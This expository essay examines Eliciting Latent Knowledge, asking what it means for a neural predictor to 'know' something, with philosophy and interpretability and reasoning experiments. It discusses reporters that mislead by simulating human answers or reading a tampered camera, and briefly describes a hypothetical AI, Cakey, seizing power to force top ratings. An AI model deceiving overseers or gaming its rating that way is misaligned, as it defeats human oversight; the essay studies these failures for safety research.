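Every definition so far depends on a choice that the network does not determine, such as which runs are possible, which probes we allow or how we divide an explanation into parts. Flint rejected all four of his candidate definitions but still believed there was something general to discover. A sceptic would say nobody has found the exact definition because there is no exact fact for it to capture. Some sceptics argue that too many interpretations of a network fit all the evidence. Others think "knows" is a convenient description that can fit a system well or badly but has no precise boundary.

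### Many interpretations make the teacher's answers true

The pseudonymous writer c.trout made the argument from interpretation on 4 November 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. c.trout described the training of a reporter in terms of logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which links its words to objects in a chosen collection. In ELK, the sentences are the answers a human teacher gives during training, and the objects are the parts of the predictor. Training searches for an interpretation that links phrases such as "the diamond is in place" to the predictor's internals and makes the teacher's answers true.

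In the vault example, predictor A's middle layer computes D (the diamond stays) and T (someone has tampered with the camera). The layer has three possible states, and an interpretation of "the diamond is in place" assigns true or false to each, so there are eight interpretations. Suppose the teacher answers correctly for the three runs in which at most one actuator fires. Two interpretations fit these answers. The literal reading makes the sentence true when D is 1, and the camera reading makes it true when D or T is 1.

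| Actuators that fire | D, T | Teacher's answer | Literal reading | Camera reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | No | No | No |
| Exactly one | 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 0, 1 | Not asked | No | Yes |

The camera reading is a scrambled interpretation in which "the diamond is in place" means what we would express as "the camera shows a diamond". A reporter using this interpretation answers "yes" during the theft, and under that interpretation the answer is true. If the teacher also gives an answer for the run in which both actuators fire, and trusts the picture, only the camera reading makes all the teacher's answers true, so training will select it.

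Larger networks allow far more interpretations. A layer of 20 on/off units has 1,048,576 possible states. If the teacher's answers cover 1,000 of them, an interpretation can still make the sentence true or false in each of the other 1,047,576. Most of these interpretations are lists with no pattern that training would never find, and c.trout accepts that more answers and a penalty on complexity would eliminate many others. For example, a dictionary that links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs would probably soon fail, because diamonds and eggs rarely behave exactly alike.

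The more serious worry is a reporter that builds a new dictionary for each question. It works out what the teacher would say, then looks for an interpretation of the predictor that makes that answer true. When one actuator fires, it links "the diamond is in place" to D, and when both fire, it links the sentence to T. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. c.trout therefore calls these reporters "Gödelizers". Some of these interpretations need infinitely many objects, which a network doesn't have, but a large network can easily accommodate a finite list of yes-or-no answers.

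A reporter's answers can easily be true under some interpretation, so rewarding the reporter for that achieves very little. Its answers need to be true under the intended interpretation. A person learning to translate between two languages gets corrections from speakers of both, but a reporter that misinterprets the predictor gets no corrections from it.

### Putnam's cherries and Quine's rabbit

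The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how we think about it. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that the simplest version shuffles which objects our words apply to, so that "cat" might apply to cherries. If we reinterpret all the other words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.

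We can do this with the vault. Suppose "run 01" names the run in which both actuators fire, "run 11" names the run in which only the second fires, and "safe" applies to the runs originally called 10 and 11 instead of 10 and 01. "The diamond is safe in run 01" is still true, because "run 01" now names a run to which "safe" applies. "The diamond is not safe in run 11" also stays true. Developers can rule out this reinterpretation because they ask each question about the run in front of them, but they have no similar way to point at the parts of the predictor that they mean.

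Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might mean cherries, and he blamed realism for this conclusion. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* summarises his view that for people who already speak a language, "cherry" simply refers to cherries, and that the puzzle arises only if we imagine a standpoint outside every language. He later rejected the argument altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. A sceptic about networks therefore can't rely on Putnam's authority. But his answer to the puzzle doesn't help a developer either, because nobody already speaks the predictor's internal language.

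W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, from *Word and Object* (1960), is closer to the developer's situation. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and the linguist can make either translation fit by adjusting how she translates other expressions, such as the one for "the same". Quine held that rival translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

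D has a similar ambiguity. In all four runs, it is 1 when the diamond stays and also when exactly one actuator fires, so either translation fits. Suppose a burglar comes through the roof while one actuator fires. D is 1, but the diamond is gone. If D means "the diamond is in place", the predictor is wrong, and a reporter that answers "yes" accurately reports the predictor's error. If D means "exactly one actuator fired", the predictor is right but represents nothing about the diamond, so the reporter's answer is fabricated.

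### Knowledge as a stance or a matter of degree

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of interpreting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We do this casually when we say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. If belief is only what this strategy ascribes from behaviour, predictors A and B must have the same beliefs because they always produce the same outputs. This definition would be a poor basis for ELK, which looks for knowledge that the outputs don't show.

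A related view is that the question of what a model believes may sometimes have no definite answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models answer some questions consistently, which suggests a belief, even if a false one, but that their answers to other questions depend on the wording. He suggests treating the wording-dependent cases as examples of what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. Suppose a model says that the diamond is gone in response to six phrasings of a question and that it is safe in response to four others. Even if we knew exactly how the model behaves, there might be no definite answer to whether it believes the diamond is gone.

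In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) is mainly concerned with misleading language about these models. A bare language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. He accepts that it encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but says that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. He also distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next in a sentence from knowing where Burundi is. For example, someone may know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about the world.

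In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he was asking when it is appropriate to say that systems built on language models have beliefs, not denying that they ever could, as some readers had thought. He describes a series of systems for which the word "belief" becomes gradually more appropriate. A bare model is entirely passive. A simple chatbot acts, but it can't check whether a pot is full of water. Systems that take in images, search the web, run code or control a robot come closer to the situations in which people learned to talk about belief. For simpler systems, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) recommends saying that they play the role of someone who has beliefs.

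On this view, the vault system as a whole, with its sensors and actuators, is a better candidate for having beliefs than the predictor inside it. Shanahan's case against attributing beliefs to a bare language model also applies less well to the predictor. He argues that a language model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether its sentences are true, because it only models which words follow which. But the predictor's loss depends on what the camera shows. Chalmers replies that even a language model may need mostly true beliefs about the world to predict text very well, and that later training often rewards true answers.

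### How much the replies recover

Vague words can have clear cases. There is no exact number of hairs below which a person becomes bald, but some people plainly are. Likewise, some cases are clearly knowledge and others clearly ignorance, even though "knows" has no precise boundary. This is a good answer to Schwitzgebel and Shanahan, and both could accept it. It doesn't answer c.trout or Quine, whose arguments apply equally to the clear cases.

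A better reply to c.trout is that a dictionary should match how the network works. The swap tests of causal abstraction check for this by determining whether the network and the algorithm have what *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the same counterfactual behaviour. A Gödelizer's dictionary fails this test because no fixed part of the network plays the role of the diamond from one question to the next. Philosophers also answered Putnam by appealing to causation, and he replied that "cause" was just another word in need of an interpretation. That reply has less force here, since developers can run the causal experiment instead of only talking about it.

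But causal tests can't exclude every scrambled dictionary. Predictor A forecasts a diamond if D or T is 1, so the rule stays the same if we swap their labels, making D mean tampering and T mean the diamond. Changing either one still affects the forecast exactly as the relabelled algorithm predicts. We can reject the swapped labels only by looking at what makes D equal to 1.

The problem becomes much worse if the dictionary can be arbitrarily complicated. *Causal Abstraction* and similar work allow an algorithm's variables to be encoded across many units, so researchers must find a map from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a perfect map exists between any deep neural network and any algorithm. One condition is that every layer gives different activations for different inputs. The total in predictor B violates this,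 but a layer with thousands of activations will usually satisfy it. In the paper's experiments on two tasks, even networks with random weights aligned almost perfectly. The maps also worked on new test inputs, so they hadn't just memorised the examples used to fit them.

Restricting the maps avoids this result. The strictest approach, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls constructive abstraction, requires a definite set of neurons for the algorithm's variable. Predictor A meets this requirement for D and T, but B doesn't. A looser approach allows only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports the common argument that later parts of a system can easily read linear information. But small networks trained to repeat sequences have developed "onion" representations that are clearly non-linear. As of August 2025, no pretrained large language model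 was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. This is encouraging, although researchers who mostly look for linear representations might miss other kinds.

Simplicity counts against a Gödelizer, which has to construct dictionaries, but it doesn't favor the literal reading over the camera reading for predictor A. Both are equally simple because each uses a single number, D for the literal reading and the output for the camera reading. If a large predictor already has a model of how people think, reading off the teacher's opinion may even be simpler than finding the diamond.

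The network's history may narrow the interpretations further. c.trout points out that "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers named it in 1846 and other speakers passed the name on. Developers could similarly watch for each new representation during training. Developers about to train a network on cats can expect a part that recognises cats to appear. But if history matters, what a network knows doesn't depend only on its weights and activations. For example, a stairwell lamp is often lit when exactly one of two switches is up. A network trained on stairwells could develop a unit identical to D, but it would be strange to say that this unit represents a diamond.

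### Chalmers and the facts that fix belief

Chalmers wants a general theory of the facts that determine what a system believes. He starts from what philosophers call radical interpretation. Donald Davidson tried to work out people's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers proposes a version for AI, in which the interpreter has the network's structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the system's most important beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence.

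Chalmers relies on two principles that appear in many philosophical theories of mental content. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the right conditions, possibly those of training. Under the use principle, a state represents something if it drives behaviour directed at that thing. He reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

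In the simple case of predictor A, how the model uses D and T does not determine their labels, but the information they carry does. In a more realistic example, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for a black tile on one square into those for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. A scrambled dictionary would be unlikely to pass both the reading test and the intervention test across many squares and positions.

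The two principles give different results for predictor B because a total of 2 carries information about tampering that B doesn't use. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory and that it isn't clear whether one is possible. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, so arguments over which is the real one are partly about words. To avoid disputes about minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. This makes it easier to say that a network represents something, but a developer would still have to choose which notion matters for elicitation.

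Even so, the choice of dictionary is much less free than the logical argument suggests. c.trout shows that a teacher's answers alone can't determine the right dictionary, but the network's structure, environment and training might still do so, at least well enough to reject the camera reading for A.

### What follows for ELK

If knowledge is a matter of degree, it makes sense to work only on clear cases. ARC already does this, and the views of Schwitzgebel and Shanahan support it. Quine's argument does not, because if no fact makes one translation correct, people's agreement about an easy case shows only that they prefer the same translation.

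Because truth is an easy standard for a translation to meet, c.trout proposes changing how developers train the reporter. They would ask it about specified pieces of the predictor, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones, and grade its answers against what interpretability experts conclude about those pieces. Its answers would then have to reflect the network's structure. An expert who studied predictor A could trace D back to the actuators and reject the camera reading. The reporter would still learn any systematic mistakes the experts made, and c.trout admits that interpretability must improve a great deal before the proposal is practical. The proposal also assumes that some translations are better than others, so it offers nothing to a thorough Quinean.

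Someone who doubts that there are facts about a network's beliefs can aim for the truth about the world instead, since the diamond is either in the vault or not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes ELK as a search for patterns in activations that point to the truth. By this standard, a reporter that reads a total of 2 in predictor B as a theft succeeds, whether or not B knows about the theft. c.trout objects that finding the truth about a complicated situation takes a lot of science, and that when the reporter and the predictor disagree, the developer doesn't learn what the predictor expects.

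Aiming at truth doesn't remove the need for interpretation either, because the reporter's training still depends on the teacher's answers. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski writes that he is interested in truth only as a way to get at meaning. It is correct but unhelpful to say that "The moon is made of blue cheese" is true if and only if the moon is made of blue cheese, because this doesn't explain how the sentence corresponds to the moon. Developers would need to explain how a pattern of activations corresponds to the world.

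The most natural way to follow Shanahan's advice about language is to drop the word "knows" and specify a task. Christiano moves in this direction when he says that "we ultimately don't care about the semantics" and suggests defining "not stealing the diamond" as keeping the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

 

For the vault, the task might be to raise an alarm whenever the diamond is gone, using the predictor's activations and no more computation than the predictor uses. In the four original runs, a reporter attached to B could do this by raising the alarm unless the total is exactly 1, and nobody would have to decide what B knew. In Christiano's version, the question is whether the normal explanation still applies, and developers could also answer that without using the word "know".

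However, developers also use "knows" to decide which failures to excuse. If a burglar comes through the roof and leaves no trace in the predictor's inputs, a fair test shouldn't penalise the reporter for missing the theft. Developers could excuse a reporter whenever no other reporter with the same resources would do better, but that rule defines knowledge by the resources needed to extract it, without using the word "knowledge".

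## Whether conclusions the model has not drawn count as known

If a theft leaves no trace in the predictor's inputs, the reporter has not failed by missing it. That is harder to say when the theft follows from information the predictor has, but the predictor never drew the conclusion. People who otherwise agree about knowledge disagree about whether such a conclusion counts as known.

A computer that stores the number 3,233 but has never tried to factor it has all the information needed to find the prime factors, 53 and 61. Under the theory of interpreted systems, the computer already knows them, because the theory treats every component as logically omniscient. Many people would say that it doesn't know them, though they might add that it could find them almost at once.

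### From four digits to six hundred

Dividing 3,233 by each prime in turn finds a factor, 53, on the sixteenth attempt. A computer can do this so quickly that it hardly matters whether the factors were already in memory.

If we replace 3,233 with a 600-digit product of two primes of about 300 digits each, the same procedure could take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions. Faster methods exist, but they are still impractical on ordinary computers, and RSA encryption relies on this.

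A number's factors follow from it in the same way whether the number is short or long, so anyone who thinks a system knows whatever follows from its state must give the same verdict on both. Anyone who thinks it knows what it could readily work out will say that it knows the factors of the short number but not those of the long one. There is no sharp boundary between the two cases. We also can't find one by ignoring easy steps, because factoring the long number consists entirely of easy steps, so the total amount of computation has to matter.

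Multiplication stays fast as the numbers grow. If somebody proposes two 300-digit factors of a number, a computer can check them immediately, although it could not have found them. A system can therefore recognise a conclusion that it can't produce.

### Implicit, explicit and tacit belief

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, named the two extremes explicit and implicit belief, terms researchers still use. An agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from that. The computer explicitly believes that the stored number is 3,233 and implicitly believes that 53 divides it. In Levesque's logic, explicit belief extends to some consequences but not all. An agent that explicitly believes "P and Q" also explicitly believes P, but it may explicitly believe P, and that P implies Q, without explicitly believing Q.

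Philosophers also distinguish between occurrent, dispositional and tacit belief. An occurrent belief is one a person is thinking about now. A dispositional belief is stored and available, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France. A tacit belief was never stored, but the person would arrive at it without effort if the question came up. Some philosophers doubt that tacit beliefs are beliefs, since the person may only be disposed to form them.

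In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal (2023) argues that someone can know a conclusion they have not drawn. Her character Ola knows how to add 2 to a number that ends in 2. She has never thought about 19,822, but she can say at once that 19,822 + 2 is 19,824. Soysal thinks Ola knew this before anyone asked, because she could already act on it. But Ola may know that her school has 6,299 students without knowing whether that number is prime. She can use it to order the right amount of school gear, but she can't answer if someone asks whether it is prime.

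This builds on Robert Stalnaker's view that knowing whether something is so means being able to make one's actions depend on it. A person can have that ability for a fact and lack it for one of the fact's logical consequences. Schwarz also follows Stalnaker in asking what we observe when we call people less than logically omniscient. We observe somebody saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" or making a stupid move in chess. The claim that people fail to give full credence to necessary truths is a theoretical description of such behaviour.

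Soysal's definition adds a limit on effort to the algorithmic account of Halpern and colleagues. An agent believes whatever she can easily compute to be true, and knows it if the computation is also correct. So an outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where a ball will land doesn't know where it will land.

Which conclusions count as known depends on the agent. Anyone can establish that 6,299 is prime by dividing it by each of the 22 primes up to 79 and finding a remainder every time. Ola would need paper and some time, but a computer with a division routine would finish almost instantly and so would count as knowing it. The definition doesn't specify how much effort is too much, and the same difficulty arises in setting a budget for extraction.

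The information someone can access also depends on the task, as with Elga and Rayo's phone books. In Stalnaker's example, an experienced outfielder knows where the ball will come down for the purpose of catching it, but may be unable to answer the question "Where is it going to land?"

### Objects in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor in much the same position as the outfielder. Their example is set in a Game of Life grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain changes in the totals with objects. An "A" has four cells and stays still. A "D" has five and moves diagonally, one square every four steps.

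The predictor considers possible histories of all the cells, discards those that conflict with the observed totals, and uses the rest to forecast future totals. It has no variable for an A or a D.

Suppose somebody asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place at step 30. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that corresponds to a D and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain this pattern at that place and time. If the total is 0.7, it answers 70%. The human simulator instead computes the block totals, applies the people's rules about objects, and gives the answer that people would reach.

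Christiano and colleagues then make the objects larger. The direct translator has to store the whole pattern and check every cell, so its size and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. They assume that the rules people use to track the objects grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator is simpler and faster, so penalising reporters for size or running time may favour the dishonest reporter.

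Did the predictor know where the D was? It had never compared any cells with the pattern, so it had no explicit beliefs about a D. But the location follows from the cells, and working it out takes little computation. Checking a region for a given pattern takes less work than advancing that region by one step, which requires examining every cell and its neighbours. This holds even if the object has a million cells. Factoring a number by trial division, by contrast, takes about ten times as long when the number has two more digits.

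The predictor's forecasts also depend on the D. When a D crosses from one block to the next, five live cells move from the first block's total to the second's. By Stalnaker's standard, the predictor knows where the D is for the purpose of forecasting totals, although it can't answer a question about the D's location.

The predictor lacks the link between the word "D" and five particular cells, which the reporter has to supply, as any translator would. So it is reasonable to credit the predictor with the knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues treat the direct translator's answer as the right one. The case is less clear for some of the people's other categories. They use "Active" as a catch-all for confusing patterns that grow and shrink, so there may be no fixed arrangement of cells for a reporter to look up. And if the question is where all the Ds are, the reporter has to search every location,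 which takes much more computation.

### Facts learned in one direction

Researchers can test these ideas on language models by teaching a model some premises and then asking for the conclusion. The simplest inference reverses a fact. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on invented facts of this kind. Some facts always had the name first and others always the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. A third group appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed.

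| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Changing the models' size, training settings or amount of data did not help them reverse facts they had learned in training. The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference but do not apply it to what they learned in training.

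A model that answers wrongly may still have drawn the conclusion. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to predict text might infer the reverse and not state it. They therefore also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, and found no detectable difference. This is good evidence that the conclusion had no influence on the output, but it doesn't rule out a trace of it elsewhere in the network.

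In another test, GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4 saw in which order, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

Later work raised the scores by changing the training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of training data and raised the share of reversed questions a one-billion-parameter model could answer from almost none to 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such fixes change inside the model, using two kinds of training that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in.

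| Facts | Model that fills in blanks | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either model, if it never had to predict the first-named item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models succeeded only if training had made them predict the first item from the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the internal representation of a reversed fact was far from that of the original, and in the model that fills in blanks it was about as far away as that of an unrelated fact. They couldn't find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse with a linear probe. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a nonlinear connection remains possible.

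If they are right, a correct answer to the reversed question doesn't show that the model inferred it, because the model was also trained on the conclusion.

### Combining two facts

A model may also fail to join two facts that it can recall separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models facts about 693 invented couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training also included a question that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The test used the same kind of question for the other 243.

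All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts and did well when they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues suspected that a network might store the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, too early to be useful. They forced one model to learn the facts in layers that were in the right order, but it still failed.

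The result changed when one of the facts came from the model's original training. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, the model could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, but without written reasoning it answered only about 20% of the questions that required both. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 64%. So how readily a model draws a conclusion can vary a great deal among facts that it recalls equally well.

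A correct answer to a question about real facts may not show that the model combined those facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer correctly without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

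Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts and some questions that combined two of them. The network learned to answer new combined questions if the second fact had already been the second step of some combined question in training. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

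By the fifth layer, the failing network had usually computed the intermediate item, the equivalent of "Hay", but the upper layers could not get from there to the answer. On questions about a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to turn it into output. Training the upper layers further on single facts, supplied as internal representations and without any combined questions, improved the results substantially. So did a design that passes the information through the same layers twice. The network already had the facts needed for the answer but could not combine them.

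In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a network of this looped kind learned to combine pairs of facts, then lost the ability as training continued, although it could still recall each fact. If a model knows whatever follows from what it has learned, this network knew the answers throughout, but if a model knows only what it can readily work out, the network knew them only for part of its training.

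### Letting the model write out its reasoning

The failures so far occur when a model has to answer at once. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, studied what happens when it can think first. They taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts about categories and fictional celebrities. A model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, for example, should conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. They then trained the model to write long reasoning by rewarding correct answers.

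On inferences of this type, the trained model did about as well as a model given all the facts in its prompt. It also improved on a second set of facts, for which it had received no reasoning training. Training on reworded and reversed versions of the first set did not improve results on the second. This suggests that the model already had the second set of facts but had not learned to recall and combine them before the reasoning training.

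Pure reversals remained difficult. The model did much better than chance but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. It proposed a name, recalled what it had learned about that person, and checked whether the description fitted. This is like finding a factor by trial division. It is practical with 30 invented celebrities, but it would not be with every composer who ever lived unless the model could narrow the list first. The checks were also unreliable.

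A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists reversing and combining facts among the fundamental weaknesses of language models. But the controlled experiments use small networks or models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show how the strongest current models would do. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap between immediate and reasoned answers may shrink as models grow.

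Written reasoning also makes it harder to say where the knowledge is. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that chooses what to compute on a scratchpad. Latent knowledge could arise both in the part that chooses the steps and in the procedure that runs on the scratchpad, and a method would have to elicit it from both.

### Verdicts and the evidence for them

The table shows the results of applying three positions to these cases, assuming that the computer has a division routine and that someone who asks about a D supplies its cell pattern.

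| Unperformed inference | Known if it follows from the state | Known only if already represented | Known if readily worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of 3,233 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Factors of a 600-digit number | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a D is at a given place | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reversed fact, immediate answer | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Two new facts combined, immediate answer | Yes | Probably not | No |
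| Two new facts combined, with written reasoning | Yes | Not until the model writes it | Yes |
| The theft, for predictor B | Yes | No | No |

Under the first position, we can show that a model knows a conclusion just by showing that its state contains the premises and proving that the conclusion follows from them. Nothing the model does afterwards could count against this, so the position is nearly useless for judging a reporter.

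To support the second position, researchers would have to find the conclusion inside the network before anyone asks for it, then show that later steps depend on it by swapping it for another. Zhang and colleagues came close to this for the intermediate item. They replaced its representation with one taken from a different fact about the same item. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer after this swap, but it did worse when they replaced the representation with noise.

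On the third position, we should test the system itself under a fixed time limit. The facts should be new, so that the model can't have learned the answer elsewhere, and the problems should vary in size, so that we can see any steep rise in the computation needed. It would also help to change a premise after training. If we teach the model that Russ is now married to somebody else, a model that works out the birthplace when asked should change its answer, while one that had stored the old answer separately should not. On Coda-Forno and colleagues' account, a reversed fact would probably stay the same after such a change.

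Predictor B gets a "no" in the last column because its single unit has no further step to work out the theft. A reporter attached to B could easily take that step, and training it to do so would be worthwhile. But the reporter would then be adding an inference, much as reasoning training gave Gemini an ability it had lacked. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants a working alarm. But if the developer wants to know whether B's reporter was withholding something when it answered "safe", the limit has to apply to what B can do without the reporter.

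## Whether the target lies in the activations for one case or in the weights

A predictor's conclusions about tonight's diamond depend on what it learned in training, and a developer might want to elicit either the conclusions or the learned facts. A conclusion about the current case, such as "the diamond is gone", is in the activations. A general fact, such as "this alloy fails when heated", is in the weights, and it stays there while the model processes inputs unrelated to the alloy.

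### What the reporter reads

Christiano and colleagues designed their reporter to read conclusions about a case. In their most detailed version, the predictor describes each case with a list of numbers, z. One part of the network computes a probability distribution over z from the earlier video and the planned actions. A second part computes a revised distribution from those inputs and the later video. A third part forecasts the later video from z. To train the reporter, the developers pick one case, sample z from its revised distribution, and give the reporter z and a question. The reporter never receives the predictor's weights.

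A developer could still ask this reporter whether the alloy fails when heated. If the case involves no hot alloy, z may contain nothing relevant, and a correct answer would have to come from the reporter's own weights. The developer would do better to give the predictor a plan that heats a part made of the alloy, and then ask whether the part breaks. This turns the general question into one about a case, but the developer has to think of the alloy first.

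Christiano and colleagues come closer to general knowledge when they discuss imitative generalization, a proposed technique for improving people's own understanding. It searches for the change to the human model of the world that lets people, with help from AI assistants, make the best predictions, while penalising changes that people consider improbable. The result is a better model for every video, rather than an answer about one of them.

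Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI called Cakey, which learns to bake cakes and eventually seizes power to force people to give it top ratings. Instead of training Cakey, developers could search for instructions that let people bake equally good cakes, gaining its skills without its goals. But the best instructions might be to run an incomprehensible physics simulation. People would then have Cakey's general knowledge but still not know whether anyone in a simulated future was alive. Christiano and colleagues therefore also need a reporter that can translate the state of the simulation in each case.

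The line between weights and activations can blur. In another of their examples, a predictor trains a small model of the objects in a scene while processing that scene. The small model's weights are activations of the larger network, but they may contain general facts about how those objects interact. A reporter would have to solve a small version of ELK for every input.

### Why one definition does not fit both

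Some definitions compare runs in which a fact is true with runs in which it is false. These definitions fail for facts that never vary, such as how the alloy behaves, which is the same in every run. Causal tests on activations can fail for a different reason, since the fact about the alloy may not affect the output on any input the developer tries.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that suits general facts. They study unlearning, which tries to remove facts from a trained model, and they compare possible training histories instead of possible inputs. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had reflected this. If the weights would then have been predictably different, they contain information about the date. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights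 after training and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

They apply this only to answers that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge.

| Test | "The diamond is gone tonight" | "This alloy fails when heated" |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations vary with the fact from input to input? | They can | No, because the fact never varies |
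| Does changing the activations change this output? | Yes, if the forecast depends on the diamond | Only if this case involves the hot alloy |
| Would the weights be different if the fact were different? | No, because training ended before tonight | Yes, if the fact affected the training data |

By the weight test, predictor A's weights contain no information about whether firing both actuators loses the diamond, even though A computes D = 0 when both fire. In a second vault, where the diamond stays in place when both actuators fire and nothing tampers with the camera, the camera would show a diamond in the same three rows as before. A predictor trained only on the actuators and the picture would get identical data from both vaults, so its weights could not differ predictably between them. D matches the diamond only because we wrote A that way. A predictor of a real building would have other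 evidence, such as footage of a thief leaving with the diamond.

### Locating and editing facts

Researchers have also tried to find the particular weights that hold a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began by recording the activations of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the representation of "Space Needle" and ran the model again, restoring the original activations at one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the middle layers' feed-forward modules, which process each position separately.

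Meng and colleagues suggested that such a module works as a memory that takes a key representing the subject and returns a value representing something about that subject. Suppose a tiny memory has weights 5 and 7. It multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the results, so it returns 5 for the key (1, 0) and 7 for the key (0, 1). If we add 4 times the first key to the weights, they become 9 and 7. The first key now returns 9, and the second still returns 7. Their editing method, ROME, makes this kind of change to a full matrix of weights and corrects for overlap between keys. On a test with 10,000 statements, the model gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after.

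If tracing finds where a fact is, editing a layer should work best for the facts traced to that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at nearly every layer tested achieved over 96% of the possible improvement, even though tracing placed many facts elsewhere. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, tracing results and editing success were related, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

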